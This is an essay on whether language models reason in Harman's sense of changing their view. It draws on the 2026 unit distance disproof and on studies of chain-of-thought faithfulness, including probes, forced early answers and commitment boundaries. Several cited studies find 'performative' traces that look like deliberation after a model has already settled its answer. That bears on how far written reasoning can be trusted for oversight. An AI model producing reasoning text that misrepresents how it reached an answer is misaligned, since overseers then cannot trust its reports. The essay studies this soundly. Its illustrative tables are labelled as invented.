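Deletion separates a supposition from an error in a text, but it doesn't show what the writer was thinking. One of the friends may have believed that everybody spent less than £20, added up the bill, and given up the belief. His notes could match the proof almost word for word, with "suppose" missing from the first line, even though he changed his view and the author of the proof did not.

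The same proof can also have different origins. Suppose three students hand in the tidy proof of 47. One worked it out after first getting 53, one copied it from the back of the book, and one guessed that the rule was to add the two counts and subtract the third, because a similar question had gone that way last week. The teacher has to judge all three the same as proofs. She might still want to give the students different marks, but to do that fairly she would need to learn something that isn't on the page, perhaps by asking each of them to count the multiples of 4 or 6.

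Writing up the proof also takes reasoning. The woman has her answer, but she still has to decide whether to start with the multiples of 3, whether to warn her reader about double counting, and whether to include the second check. She may plan to include the check and then cut it. These are changes in view in Harman's sense, but they are about her reader, not the integers in the proof. So a written proof does have a process behind it, though perhaps not the one that found the result.

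### Three answers to "why 47?"

Someone who asks the woman why she thinks the answer is 47 could get any of these replies:

- Because 33 + 20 counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, and 53 − 6 is 47.
- Because my sister told me, and she is good at this sort of thing.
- I got 53 at first, then I remembered the multiples of 15, and then I counted again another way.

The reply about double counting justifies the claim. The reply about the sister explains why the woman believes it, and the reply that starts with 53 describes how she came to believe it. All three can answer the same question, and in conversation people move between them without noticing.

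A false premise ruins a justification, but an explanation of a belief can be accurate even when it cites something false. "I thought it was 53 because I forgot about the multiples of 15" is a correct explanation of a wrong answer. That explanation would be wrong if the speaker had never got 53, however well 33 + 20 − 6 supports 47. Govier draws a similar distinction, in which an argument supports a claim that somebody may doubt, whereas an explanation usually accounts for something that everyone involved already accepts.

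The same sentence can justify a belief and correctly explain why someone holds it, as when the woman believes the answer is 47 because of the calculation she gives. But Harman observes that people typically invent their reasons on the spot and, when shown that those reasons are inadequate, produce others and keep the judgment. Their justifications may all be excellent, yet any they offer as an explanation of their view is probably false, since they would have held the view without it.

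### The unit distance proof

The unit distance problem, which an internal OpenAI model solved in May 2026, lets us compare these kinds of text in a serious case. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a grid with finer spacing can give more. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains that with a spacing of one fifth, each point away from the edges has 12 neighbours at distance one, because 3² + 4² = 5² as well as 0² + 5² = 5². Erdős showed that the number of pairs in the best such grids grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Most experts agreed with him. The model disproved the conjecture, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May.

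The proof runs roughly as follows. The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some primes factor further among these numbers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor from each such pair and multiplying the chosen factors gives many numbers of the same length, and so many grid points at the same distance from a given one. Erdős got more of these points by using more primes.

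The model's proof keeps a fixed list of t primes and enlarges the number system instead. In a system of size f, each prime on the list breaks into f pairs of factors, so there are 2^(tf) ways of choosing one from each pair. Not all the choices are usable, but the proof chooses the number systems so that the number of usable ones still grows exponentially with f. Each gives a step of length exactly one from one point of a high-dimensional grid to another. Cutting out a finite piece of the grid and keeping one coordinate of every point leaves n points in the plane, with

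n ≤ e^(Bf) and at least ½ · n · e^(γf/2) pairs at distance one,

where B and γ are positive constants. The first inequality means that e^f is at least n^(1/B). Substituting this into the second gives at least ½ · n^(1 + γ/2B) pairs, which exceeds n^(1+δ) for δ = γ/4B once n is large. That is a fixed power of n more than Erdős allowed.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* contains several kinds of text, including the proof and a short history of it. OpenAI gave the model an AI-written statement of the problem, which asked for either a proof or a disproof and ruled out partial progress. An AI grader judged the output very likely correct, and only after that did people at the company look at it. They checked and rewrote it with AI help, then sent a draft to outside mathematicians, who confirmed it. The paper has no human author, but the blog Computational Complexity (2026)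 reports that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. All of these events took place before the model started or after it had finished.

The model's final answer comes next, reproduced word for word over about three pages. In the rest of the paper, people present an edited version of the same proof, with references added and the steps reorganized. Comparing the two versions shows how little of a proof's form comes from its discovery. The model's answer constructs the number systems first and the points in the plane last. The edited version assumes the number systems, constructs the points, and then shows that suitable number systems exist. Both orders are mathematically valid, and neither is evidence of which idea came first.

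Only the editors' version contains a proof by contradiction. Both versions need a placement of the window on the grid that contains at least an average proportion of unit pairs. The model's answer works out the averages and uses "hence" to conclude that some placement is good enough. The editors spelled out this step by supposing that every placement was worse than that, in which case the averages could not be what they are. This is the same form of argument as the one about the five friends. Here the supposition entered the text when people revised it for readers, after the result had been found and checked.

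In a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) give a shorter proof of the theorem, using Will Sawin's idea that a single prime is enough. They call the model's handling of many primes "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. The model's proof gave an exponent of 1 + δ without specifying δ, while theirs gives an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) then raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. He could do this without knowing how the model had arrived at its proof, as he could have with a stranger's proof.

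The companion paper also contains good examples of explanations of belief. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, describes why he had thought Erdős was right. The conjecture would imply another famous conjecture about distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had since all but proved, so he expected someone to prove this one eventually. His explanation of why he held the belief may be exactly right, even though the belief was false.

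### The published chain of thought

OpenAI also released a condensed version of the model's reasoning trace, which two experts made with Codex. Quanta Magazine called it a "rewritten summary", while OpenAI's announcement calls it an "abridged version". An abridgement keeps the model's own sentences, but a rewritten summary may use someone else's wording. According to the newsletter Natural 20, the model had produced hundreds of pages, and *Scientific American* reported that the outside experts saw only an edited version.

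Alon and colleagues quote a passage in which the model wrote that the best arrangements might require algebraic numbers of enormous degree, that this might be a source of counterexamples, and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar, another of the nine, writes that the model went quickly through a vast range of ideas. He says the turning point was a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", after which the model worked towards the proof quite methodically. This supposition differs from the one in the dinner proof because the model adopted it in the hope that it was true, and kept it.

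Such a document is better evidence that an idea occurs in the trace than of how much of the trace it takes up. Editors who shorten hundreds of pages have little reason to invent a remark about number fields, so the idea very likely was there. Shankar's observation that a significant majority of the thoughts aim at a counterexample is less secure, because cutting changes proportions. If the editors removed more of the failed attempts to prove the conjecture than of the failed attempts to refute it, the model would look more single-minded than it was. Cutting could also distort how quickly the model seems to have moved on from a failed idea.

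One small choice in the proof shows how the three kinds of text can differ. The model built its number systems in layers whose sizes are powers of 3. Alon and colleagues used powers of 2, which they found slightly simpler to write down, and they say it is unclear why the model used 3. Its final answer gives the reason that 3 avoids complications with the prime 2 and with the real numbers. This is a good mathematical reason, because the proof needs the systems to be real, and layers of odd size keep them real without any further condition. The mathematicians also found a line in the chain of thought about "nuisances" that go away with 3. This suggests that the stated reason played a part, though the evidence is limited because the document was edited. The proof would be just as valid if the model had used 3 only because a paper it had learned from did.

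The proof doesn't show where its ideas came from, which matters for credit. Closely related constructions were already in the literature, some of them by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, points out that if a human author failed to cite such work, mathematicians would assume that the author had found the ideas independently. Nobody can assume that of a model trained on the literature. The edited version of the proof cites Hajir and Maire, but people added those references afterwards, so they identify work the argument resembles without showing where the model got it.

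A successful proof also does not show how often other attempts failed. Understanding AI reports, from a chart published by OpenAI, that the model solves the problem in only about half of its attempts even with the largest computing budget. It adds that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got a disproof from GPT-5.5, a model that was already publicly available, by giving it a small hint. Wood notes more broadly that the result does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. None of this makes the proof less valid, but it would matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to trust the next one without checking it.

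Gowers wondered whether AI systems search for proofs much less efficiently than people do. He saw no obvious sign of this inefficiency in the chain of thought, but said a lot of additional "actual thought" might be going on behind each step the model presents. If so, it would be in the activations, which OpenAI did not publish.

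## What could count as a view in a language model

If a language model reasons in Harman's sense, it must have something it can adopt, keep or drop while it writes. Its parameters are fixed, so they can't fill this role. The text and the activations the model computes from it do change.

Researchers can get an answer out of a half-finished trace in three ways, and each of the results has some claim to be the model's view at that point:

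- The encoded answer is the one that the model's activations point to. Researchers estimate it with a probe.
- The forced answer is the one the model would give if someone stopped it now.
- The stated answer is the one that the text so far asserts, if it asserts any.

These can conflict. Suppose the counting question is multiple choice, with 47 and 53 among the options. The readings below are invented but consistent with the five-line trace.

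| After line | Stated answer | Forced answer | Encoded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 53 | 47 |
| 2 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| 3 | none | 47 | 47 |
| 4 | 47 | 47 | 47 |

If the stated answer is the model's view, the model adopted 53, gave it up, and then adopted 47, as the woman did. If the forced answer is its view, it changed its mind once, during line 3. If the encoded answer is its view, it never changed its mind, and it resembles a teacher who writes a common mistake on the board, says "wait", and corrects it for the benefit of the class. Nobody thinks the teacher believed 53, but that is because we know a good deal about teachers besides what they write on boards.

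### Stopping a model early

Forced answering is older than reasoning models. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues used it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They prompted the model to think step by step about eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its texts averaged about four sentences. They then cut each text off after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. They reasoned that if the answer had stopped changing, the conclusion was already inevitable when the model wrote the remaining sentences.

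The written steps changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. These changes did not always improve accuracy much. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, the steps changed the answer more often than on any set except algebra, but accuracy rose only from 42 to 43 per cent.

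Larger models depended less on the steps they wrote out. On seven of the eight sets, writing out steps changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. On sums, too, the answer was more likely to be the same with or without the steps when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

Lanham and colleagues could tell that the model's answer had stopped changing, but they had no separate way of looking inside the model, so they could not tell whether anything in its activations had settled.

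### Three readings of the same trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) took all three readings from the same traces. They studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Both models answered two tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of an exam covering 57 subjects, and most of its questions test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to answer.

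They trained attention probes to read the encoded answer. Such a probe learns how much weight to give each token in the trace so far, combines the tokens' activations, and outputs a probability for each of the four options. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux traces cut at random points, so each probe had to predict the model's eventual choice from any amount of text. On R1, the best probe was right 88 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that used one token at a time was right 32 per cent of the time, where chance was about 28. An attention probe trained on random answers also stayed at chance, which is evidence that the successful probes were reading information already in the activations rather than solving the questions themselves.

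To get the forced answer, the researchers cut the trace after a step, closed the model's thinking section, and wrote the start of its final answer, stopping just before the letter. They then measured the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the next token.

To identify the stated answer, they gave the text so far to a separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it to name the option the original model seemed to be heading for, without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no leaning.

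All three methods were scored on whether they matched the model's final answer, right or wrong. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer matched it well from the beginning of the trace, while the outside reader did so only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared the two tests by measuring how steeply each method's accuracy rose. If the probe's accuracy goes from 70 to 95 per cent over a trace while the reader's goes from 5 to 95, the reader's line is steeper because the text gradually reveals what the probe could detect all along. Their rate is the difference between the two slopes, averaged over the trace, and it is near zero when each stretch of text raises both methods' accuracy equally.

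| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the recall questions and the hard questions is very clear for R1. They call its behaviour on the recall questions performative, meaning that it kept producing text that reads like deliberation without disclosing an answer it was already confident of. For GPT-OSS the difference is one of degree, with the rate on the hard questions about half the rate on the recall questions. That figure is also less certain, because GPT-OSS writes shorter traces and its probe, trained only on MMLU-Redux, averaged 51 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, against 68 per cent for R1's.

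Even when the rate is near zero, the text may not disclose everything, because two lines with the same slope can still be some distance apart. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answer stayed ahead of the reader.

Two of R1's traces illustrate the behaviour behind the averages. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe put more than 90 per cent on option B before the trace began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence did not change. The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe initially favoured B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in B rose to 90 per cent as the trace worked through the options. At step 38 the trace considered the difference between the two versions, and the stated answer and the probe's prediction changed at about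 the same time.

The probe was accurate enough to be used to stop R1 early. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97 per cent of R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80 per cent confidence also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens. So even on the hard questions, R1 wrote a lot of text after the probe had become fairly confident.

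Boppana and colleagues also compared R1 with four smaller models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that were trained on its output. On MMLU-Redux, probes could read the answer earlier in larger models. The best probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The three middle models gave similar results, and R1's probe was accurate almost at once. A larger model probably knows more of the answers already, so it has less to work out in writing. This agrees with what Lanham and colleagues found using a different method and an older kind of model. But the small models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so they differ from R1 in more than size.

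### Backtracking and confidence

Line 3 of the counting trace begins with "Wait". If words like that coincide with changes in the encoded answer, they are evidence of reasoning in Harman's sense. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step in which a model corrected itself, had a sudden realization, or reconsidered something. They then selected the traces in which the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout.

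For R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 traces met this condition. These traces had about 2 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. For both models, marked steps were about twice as common where the model was less sure.

According to the paper's abstract, such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. That is too strong for these figures. In traces where the probe stayed above 90 per cent throughout, the rate was still two steps in every hundred, which is less than half the rate elsewhere but well above zero. Difficulty alone could also explain the difference. People write "wait" more often when working on hard problems, and a model that had only learned to copy this habit would do the same.

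A stricter test is whether the word and the shift come at the same time. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of 20 per cent or more in the probe's top option from one step to the next, then checked for marked steps within the next ten. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift, as though the model were writing about a change that had already happened. On GPQA-Diamond, that pattern disappeared. For GPT-OSS, the marked steps seemed to come before the shifts, which would suggest that writing "wait" helped to cause the change. The results also depended heavily on the window length and the minimum size of shift. They conclude that the connection holds across whole questions but not reliably from step to step.

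### A letter is not yet a belief

The probe and the forced answer both give one number for each of the four letters. Believing that 47 integers are divisible by 3 or 5 seems to be more than a tendency to print "A" after a certain text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe what Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street call the bridging problem, which is that there is no agreed way to get from a model's probabilities for tokens to degrees of belief in propositions. A model could put 90 per cent on "A" because it has counted correctly, because 47 looks like the kind of number textbooks choose, or because it favours the first option when unsure.

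Early answers are not a product of the four-letter format, which removes some of this worry. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained to forecast news events, which replied in a few words of its own. They gave it an empty thinking section and made it answer immediately. This forced answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning on 67 per cent of test questions, and on 64 and 56 per cent of questions in two sets unlike its training data.

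The model also gave probabilities to candidates other than the forced answer. For two thirds of the questions, reasoning mainly concentrated the probability on the candidate that was already most likely. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4 per cent of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72 per cent of the time. This looks more like an increase in degree of belief than the replacement of one flat belief with another. Harman's account is mostly about flat beliefs, so it may need adjusting to fit a model.

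### Information that the model may not use

A probe may read a model's coming answer from some part of the activations that plays no role in producing it. According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition. They report that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, which suggests that those probes had learned something other than truth.

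Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires altering the model's activations and watching what it does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) did this with a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. They broke its activations down into many components, called features, and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output up to 27 per cent of the time. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6 per cent of the time, and removing random ones 1 per cent. Only about 12 per cent of the features that looked important from the probe's weights were also among those most important to the model.

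*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a more direct test on yes-or-no questions. The probe supplies a direction w in the space of activations, along which "yes" and "no" lie at opposite ends. At every token after the question, the researchers add a multiple of it to the model's activations x:

x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Pushing hard enough in any direction might disrupt a model's answers, so researchers compare the result with a push in a random direction. If the probe's direction flips many more answers than a random one, the model is using what the probe reads. Boppana and colleagues did not alter activations in this way. Their forced answers help fill the gap because the model itself has to produce the letter, but those answers have their own difficulties.

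Just before the model writes "53" in line 2, its activations must contain whatever it takes to write "53". Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe which seems to find the answer a model has settled on could be detecting only a candidate it is about to mention. They trained two probes of the same design on artificial puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, named a wrong candidate. The probe for the name about to appear was right 97 per cent of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Sixteen tokens before the text of the conclusion first named the final answer, a probe could not find it, but one token before, it was right 86 per cent of the time.

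This weakens *Reasoning Theater* less than it might seem. In those puzzles, the model wrote its steps as ordinary output, with its thinking mode switched off. Han and colleagues also tested a model with thinking switched on, using MMLU questions and a probe that took in the whole trace so far. There, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. That setup is close to the one Boppana and colleagues used. R1's probes also beat chance while the model was still processing the question, when it wasn't about to name any candidate. Han and colleagues could not say why their two cases differed, because one of their probes failed to train in a matched comparison.

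### Answering under pressure

Forced answering has the advantage that the model produces the answer itself, in the same way it produces its usual answers. But a reasoning model that has learned to write long traces seldom meets one that breaks off after three steps and is followed at once by the final answer. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this is why forced answers from the smaller models were less accurate than their probes. For two of those models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the forced answers matched the eventual answer less well in the second half of the trace than in the first. The interrupted model may complete whatever calculation is under way and give a plausible result. After line 2 of the counting trace, that result would be 53, regardless of what the activations encoded.

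Forcing a model to answer early may not reveal its view, and the same is true of people. If an examiner calls time when a student is halfway through a problem, she may write down only a guess. Before that, she may have had no view about the answer but a clear view about what to do next. Harman counted plans as part of a person's view, and a forced answer leaves them out. So a model that would answer 53 if stopped now may not currently accept 53.

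### Whether "reasoning" is the right word

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, makes a more basic objection. Definitions of reasoning mostly come down to thinking about something logically and systematically, and Højer argues that this doesn't describe what language models compute. He treats a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. For such a function to be logical, rewording the text without changing its logic should leave the probabilities almost the same, and a conclusion that follows from the text by a rule like modus ponens should get a probability close to 1. Training doesn't guarantee either, because it only rewards matching patterns in the data, and models often fail both conditions. Højer would rather call what they do "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from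 a sample.

Harman would not have accepted the second requirement even for people, as the case of the man and the kitchen clock shows. If reasoning isn't a matter of following rules of logic, a model doesn't fail to reason just because it sometimes breaks them. It also doesn't matter much that the model's output depends only on the text so far, which includes its own earlier lines, because it can still correct line 2 in line 3. Millière and Buckner add that early training on token prediction doesn't show that models only predict tokens, since the objective that shaped a system isn't a full description of what it does.

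The first requirement is harder to dismiss. If the model's answer changed from 47 to 53 when someone asked about "whole numbers" instead of "integers", it would be odd to say that it had a view about how many there are, because its disposition to give an answer would be tied to the wording of the question.

### A view as whatever does the job

All these objections suppose that a belief has to be a certain kind of thing. One reply is to define a view by what it does. In Harman's account, a view guides what a person says and does, stays in place when nothing counts against it, and gives way when something does. On a functional account, any state of a model that does these things is a view, whatever it is made of. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts such an account, partly because it is more liberal than the main alternative, on which a system believes something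 only if it contains an explicit representation of it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the functional idea into a test. If a model has a degree of belief about something, it should show in many kinds of behaviour, not only in one multiple-choice answer. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and the direction of a social science experiment's result. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability, some asking for a practical decision, and some offering a bet.

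They then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a and b are fixed for each prompt. When b is positive, the model becomes more likely to say yes as z increases, and the two answers are equally likely when logit(z) = −a/b. So a model that ought to order a kidney test whenever its belief is above one third should have a switching point near z = 1/3. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others.

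For the most capable models, the predictions put a model's responses to two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. These results partly answer the worry about four letters, because the number that predicts a stated probability also predicts a bet or a vote. The researchers also let a model reason for a while, split the conversation into several copies, and compared the copies' beliefs. They found that beliefs change meaningfully during reasoning, so a capable model has something that can change, at least on questions with two possible answers.

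But Smolin and Wilder infer z from behaviour and don't locate it in the activations, so their result doesn't settle whether the view is the encoded, forced or stated answer. The encoded answer might do one part of the job of a view and the stated answer another. When R1 went through the options for "New World Order", the encoded answer was the best guide to what it would finally choose, but the text it had written was still an input to each later step. In the counting trace, line 3 corrects a statement that exists only in line 2.

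*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also points out that models' beliefs are far less stable than those of people or animals, and depend much more on context. A sentence in the prompt can replace them, and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A man who agrees to play a flat-earther in a sketch hasn't changed his mind about the earth. If a model says the earth is flat after a similar request, the functional account needs a way to tell whether the model has changed its view or is playing a part, and its behaviour in that one conversation may not be enough to settle this.

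Philosophers with stricter standards will say that the functional account leaves something out. Millière and Buckner cite Paul Boghossian's condition that a person who infers a conclusion must take her premises to support it. Tokens are often chosen partly at random, so an unlucky one early in a trace could change the answer from 47 to 53. That would be a change in view on the functional account, but the model would not have made it for a reason. Millière and Buckner also describe less demanding accounts, which require only that the steps follow a general procedure rather than memorized associations, and they think the evidence that models can meet that standard is growing.

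Harman also counted deliberately keeping a belief as reasoning, which makes a steady probe reading harder to interpret. R1's three passes through the options might have been real checks that happened to confirm its answer, or they might have made no difference. The probe's steady 90 per cent is consistent with both. To tell them apart, we would need to know what would have happened if a check had gone wrong, for instance if line 5 of the counting trace had come to 48. Lanham and colleagues did something similar when they planted a mistake in a model's written steps and let it continue. The final answer often changed on algebra problems but hardly ever on the easiest science questions.

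## Before and after the answer settles

Commitment is the point in a trace after which the answer the model would give no longer changes. If researchers can find that point, they can study what the text does before and after it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for it in three open-weight reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4.

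### Finding the boundary

They forced the model to answer after every sentence of each trace, and once with no trace. Each time they recorded the *step confidence*, the probability the model gave to the first token of its most likely answer.

Call the step confidence p₀ with no trace and pₙ with the whole trace. The threshold τ lies halfway between them:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

Each sentence then falls into one of three stages:

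- No guess: the step confidence is at or below τ.
- Passing guess: the step confidence is above τ, but the answer differs from the one the model ends with.
- Final guess: the step confidence is above τ, and the answer is the one the model ends with.

The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest single rise in step confidence.

Suppose a model answers the counting question without answer options, and each line of the five-line trace counts as one step. The figures below are invented.

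| Text so far | Forced answer | Step confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 0.15 | | no guess |
| to line 1 | 53 | 0.15 | 0 | no guess |
| to line 2 | 53 | 0.60 | +0.45 | passing guess |
| to line 3 | 47 | 0.30 | −0.30 | no guess |
| to line 4 | 47 | 0.95 | +0.65 | final guess |
| to line 5 | 47 | 0.96 | +0.01 | final guess |

The threshold is 0.15 + ½(0.96 − 0.15), or 0.555. After line 2 the model is confident enough in 53 for it to count as a guess, but it has abandoned that guess by the end. The largest rise comes with line 4, so line 4 is the boundary, and the model wrote the second count in line 5 after committing to its answer.

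The paper defines step confidence in two slightly different ways. The main text and the table use the model's confidence in whatever answer it currently favours. An appendix uses the probability of the first token of the final answer. Under the appendix's definition, the confidence after line 2 would be the probability of 47, which can't be more than 0.40, and line 2 would count as having no guess. Both definitions put the boundary at line 4, but passing guesses make sense only under the first.

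### Passing guesses

Scalena and colleagues used two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles, and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. On gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces, step confidence was mostly close to its starting level or its final level. The largest rise in confidence within a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to arrive in one sentence, as it does in the invented table.

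How early the answer settled depended mainly on the model. Gemma's answer often settled only 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the trace, while gpt-oss-20b's settled between 43 and 68 per cent of the way through.

Many of gpt-oss-20b's traces went straight from no guess to the final guess. A good proportion contained one or more passing guesses, which the model gave an average probability of 0.69 before abandoning them. These traces were more than twice as long as the direct ones, at 688 tokens against 306. The passing guesses largely recurred across traces sampled for the same mathematics question. For a typical pair of traces, 71 per cent of the guesses that appeared in either appeared in both.

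This is the best evidence in the study for reasoning in Harman's sense, because the model would have given one answer at first and a different one some sentences later. The doubt raised in the discussion of forced answers remains, since a model that has just written "so the answer is 53" may give 53 when stopped because those words are in front of it.

The researchers kept only traces that had improved the output. The model had to answer wrongly without the trace, and the trace had to raise its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. This was a sensible way to find traces that affect the answer, but it excludes two kinds that matter here. The first is traces for questions the model could have answered immediately, where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text. Excluding these questions may make difficulty look less important than it is, which could affect Scalena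 and colleagues' conclusion that model family matters more than difficulty. The second is traces that end in a wrong answer, so the sample would miss any case where a late check moved a model from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Changing the numbers

They also tested the two sides of the boundary by altering the text. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on the harder set of competition problems, they raised or lowered a random share of the numbers by between 1 and 5 each. Then they forced an answer and counted how often it stayed the same.

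| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept, altering text up to the boundary | Answer kept, altering text after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 61 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 27 per cent | 72 per cent |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the two columns differ in more than the position of the altered numbers. When the researchers altered the earlier text, they deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had to answer from the altered calculation, with no later check to catch the error. When they altered the later text, they left the earlier text intact, so the model still had the whole correct calculation. The comparison would have been fairer if the model could have kept writing after its earlier numbers were changed.

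The later text has some influence on the answer. When half the later numbers were wrong, the model kept its answer in only 72 per cent of runs, although the correct calculation was still there and the model had been confident in its result. In the original trace, the later text did not change the answer because the two were consistent.

That behavior is consistent with checking, but also with copying, because the text after the boundary often restates the answer, and a model could repeat an altered restatement. The test didn't separate restatements from calculations, so we can't tell from it which happened. Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the result. They are more careful in their list of limitations, where they allow that the text may adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions.

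### Nine open models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured commitment without interrupting the model. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to the activations at some layer, as though no layers remained, and gives a probability for every possible next token. They tracked the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed once that probability passed 0.3. At every step, they compared the model's commitment with whether the correct answer had appeared in the trace by then.

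Over nine open models and seven tests, the two agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average. Agreement varied greatly with the type of question. It was only 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of puzzles about finding paths through a network, and 92 per cent for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output on a set of knowledge questions. Where the two disagreed, 58 per cent of the flagged events were what Li and colleagues call confabulated steps, during which the probability of the correct answer moves by less than 0.02. Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text written after the model has settled on an answer.

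The definition also counts a step if the correct answer has already appeared in the text while its probability stays low throughout, which could easily happen when a model lists the options before considering them. On the knowledge questions, the answer did tend to appear in the text before the readout was confident. So 58 per cent is not an estimate of how much disagreement comes after commitment. The paper also reports that the committed answer never changed during any of the 1,704 such steps in 314 traces. But the researchers had selected these steps because the probability hardly moved, so a change of answer was nearly impossible.

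Their experiments with altered text are more informative. In 1,733 traces, they replaced the words of a confabulated step with words of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. On a test made of chains of invented logical rules, the same replacement lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. They also cut traces at a confabulated step, forced an answer, and compared it with the answer from a cut one or two steps away. Cutting at the confabulated step gave better answers on logic puzzles and knowledge questions but made no difference on competition mathematics or graduate-level science. They chose to cut where the correct answer was most probable, which gives that cut an advantage.

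On some tasks, then, much of the trace can be cut without any loss. The evidence is much weaker for tasks that involve real calculation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that cutting there may remove computation the model still needs. A low agreement score also does not mean that a trace is useless. Across 35 combinations of model and test, traces tended to raise accuracy most where agreement was lowest, although this pattern disappears without the network puzzles.

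### The argument from an unchanged view

These findings suggest a simple argument that the text after commitment is not reasoning:

1. Reasoning is change in view.
2. After the boundary, the model's view does not change.
3. So the text after the boundary is not reasoning.

The first premise leaves out deliberately keeping a view, which Harman also counted as reasoning. The woman with the counting problem believed the answer was 47 after her subtraction, and still believed it after counting another way. If someone had stopped her after each line and asked for her answer, her boundary would have been at line 4, like the model's. Her second count would have come after it, but nobody would conclude that she had stopped reasoning.

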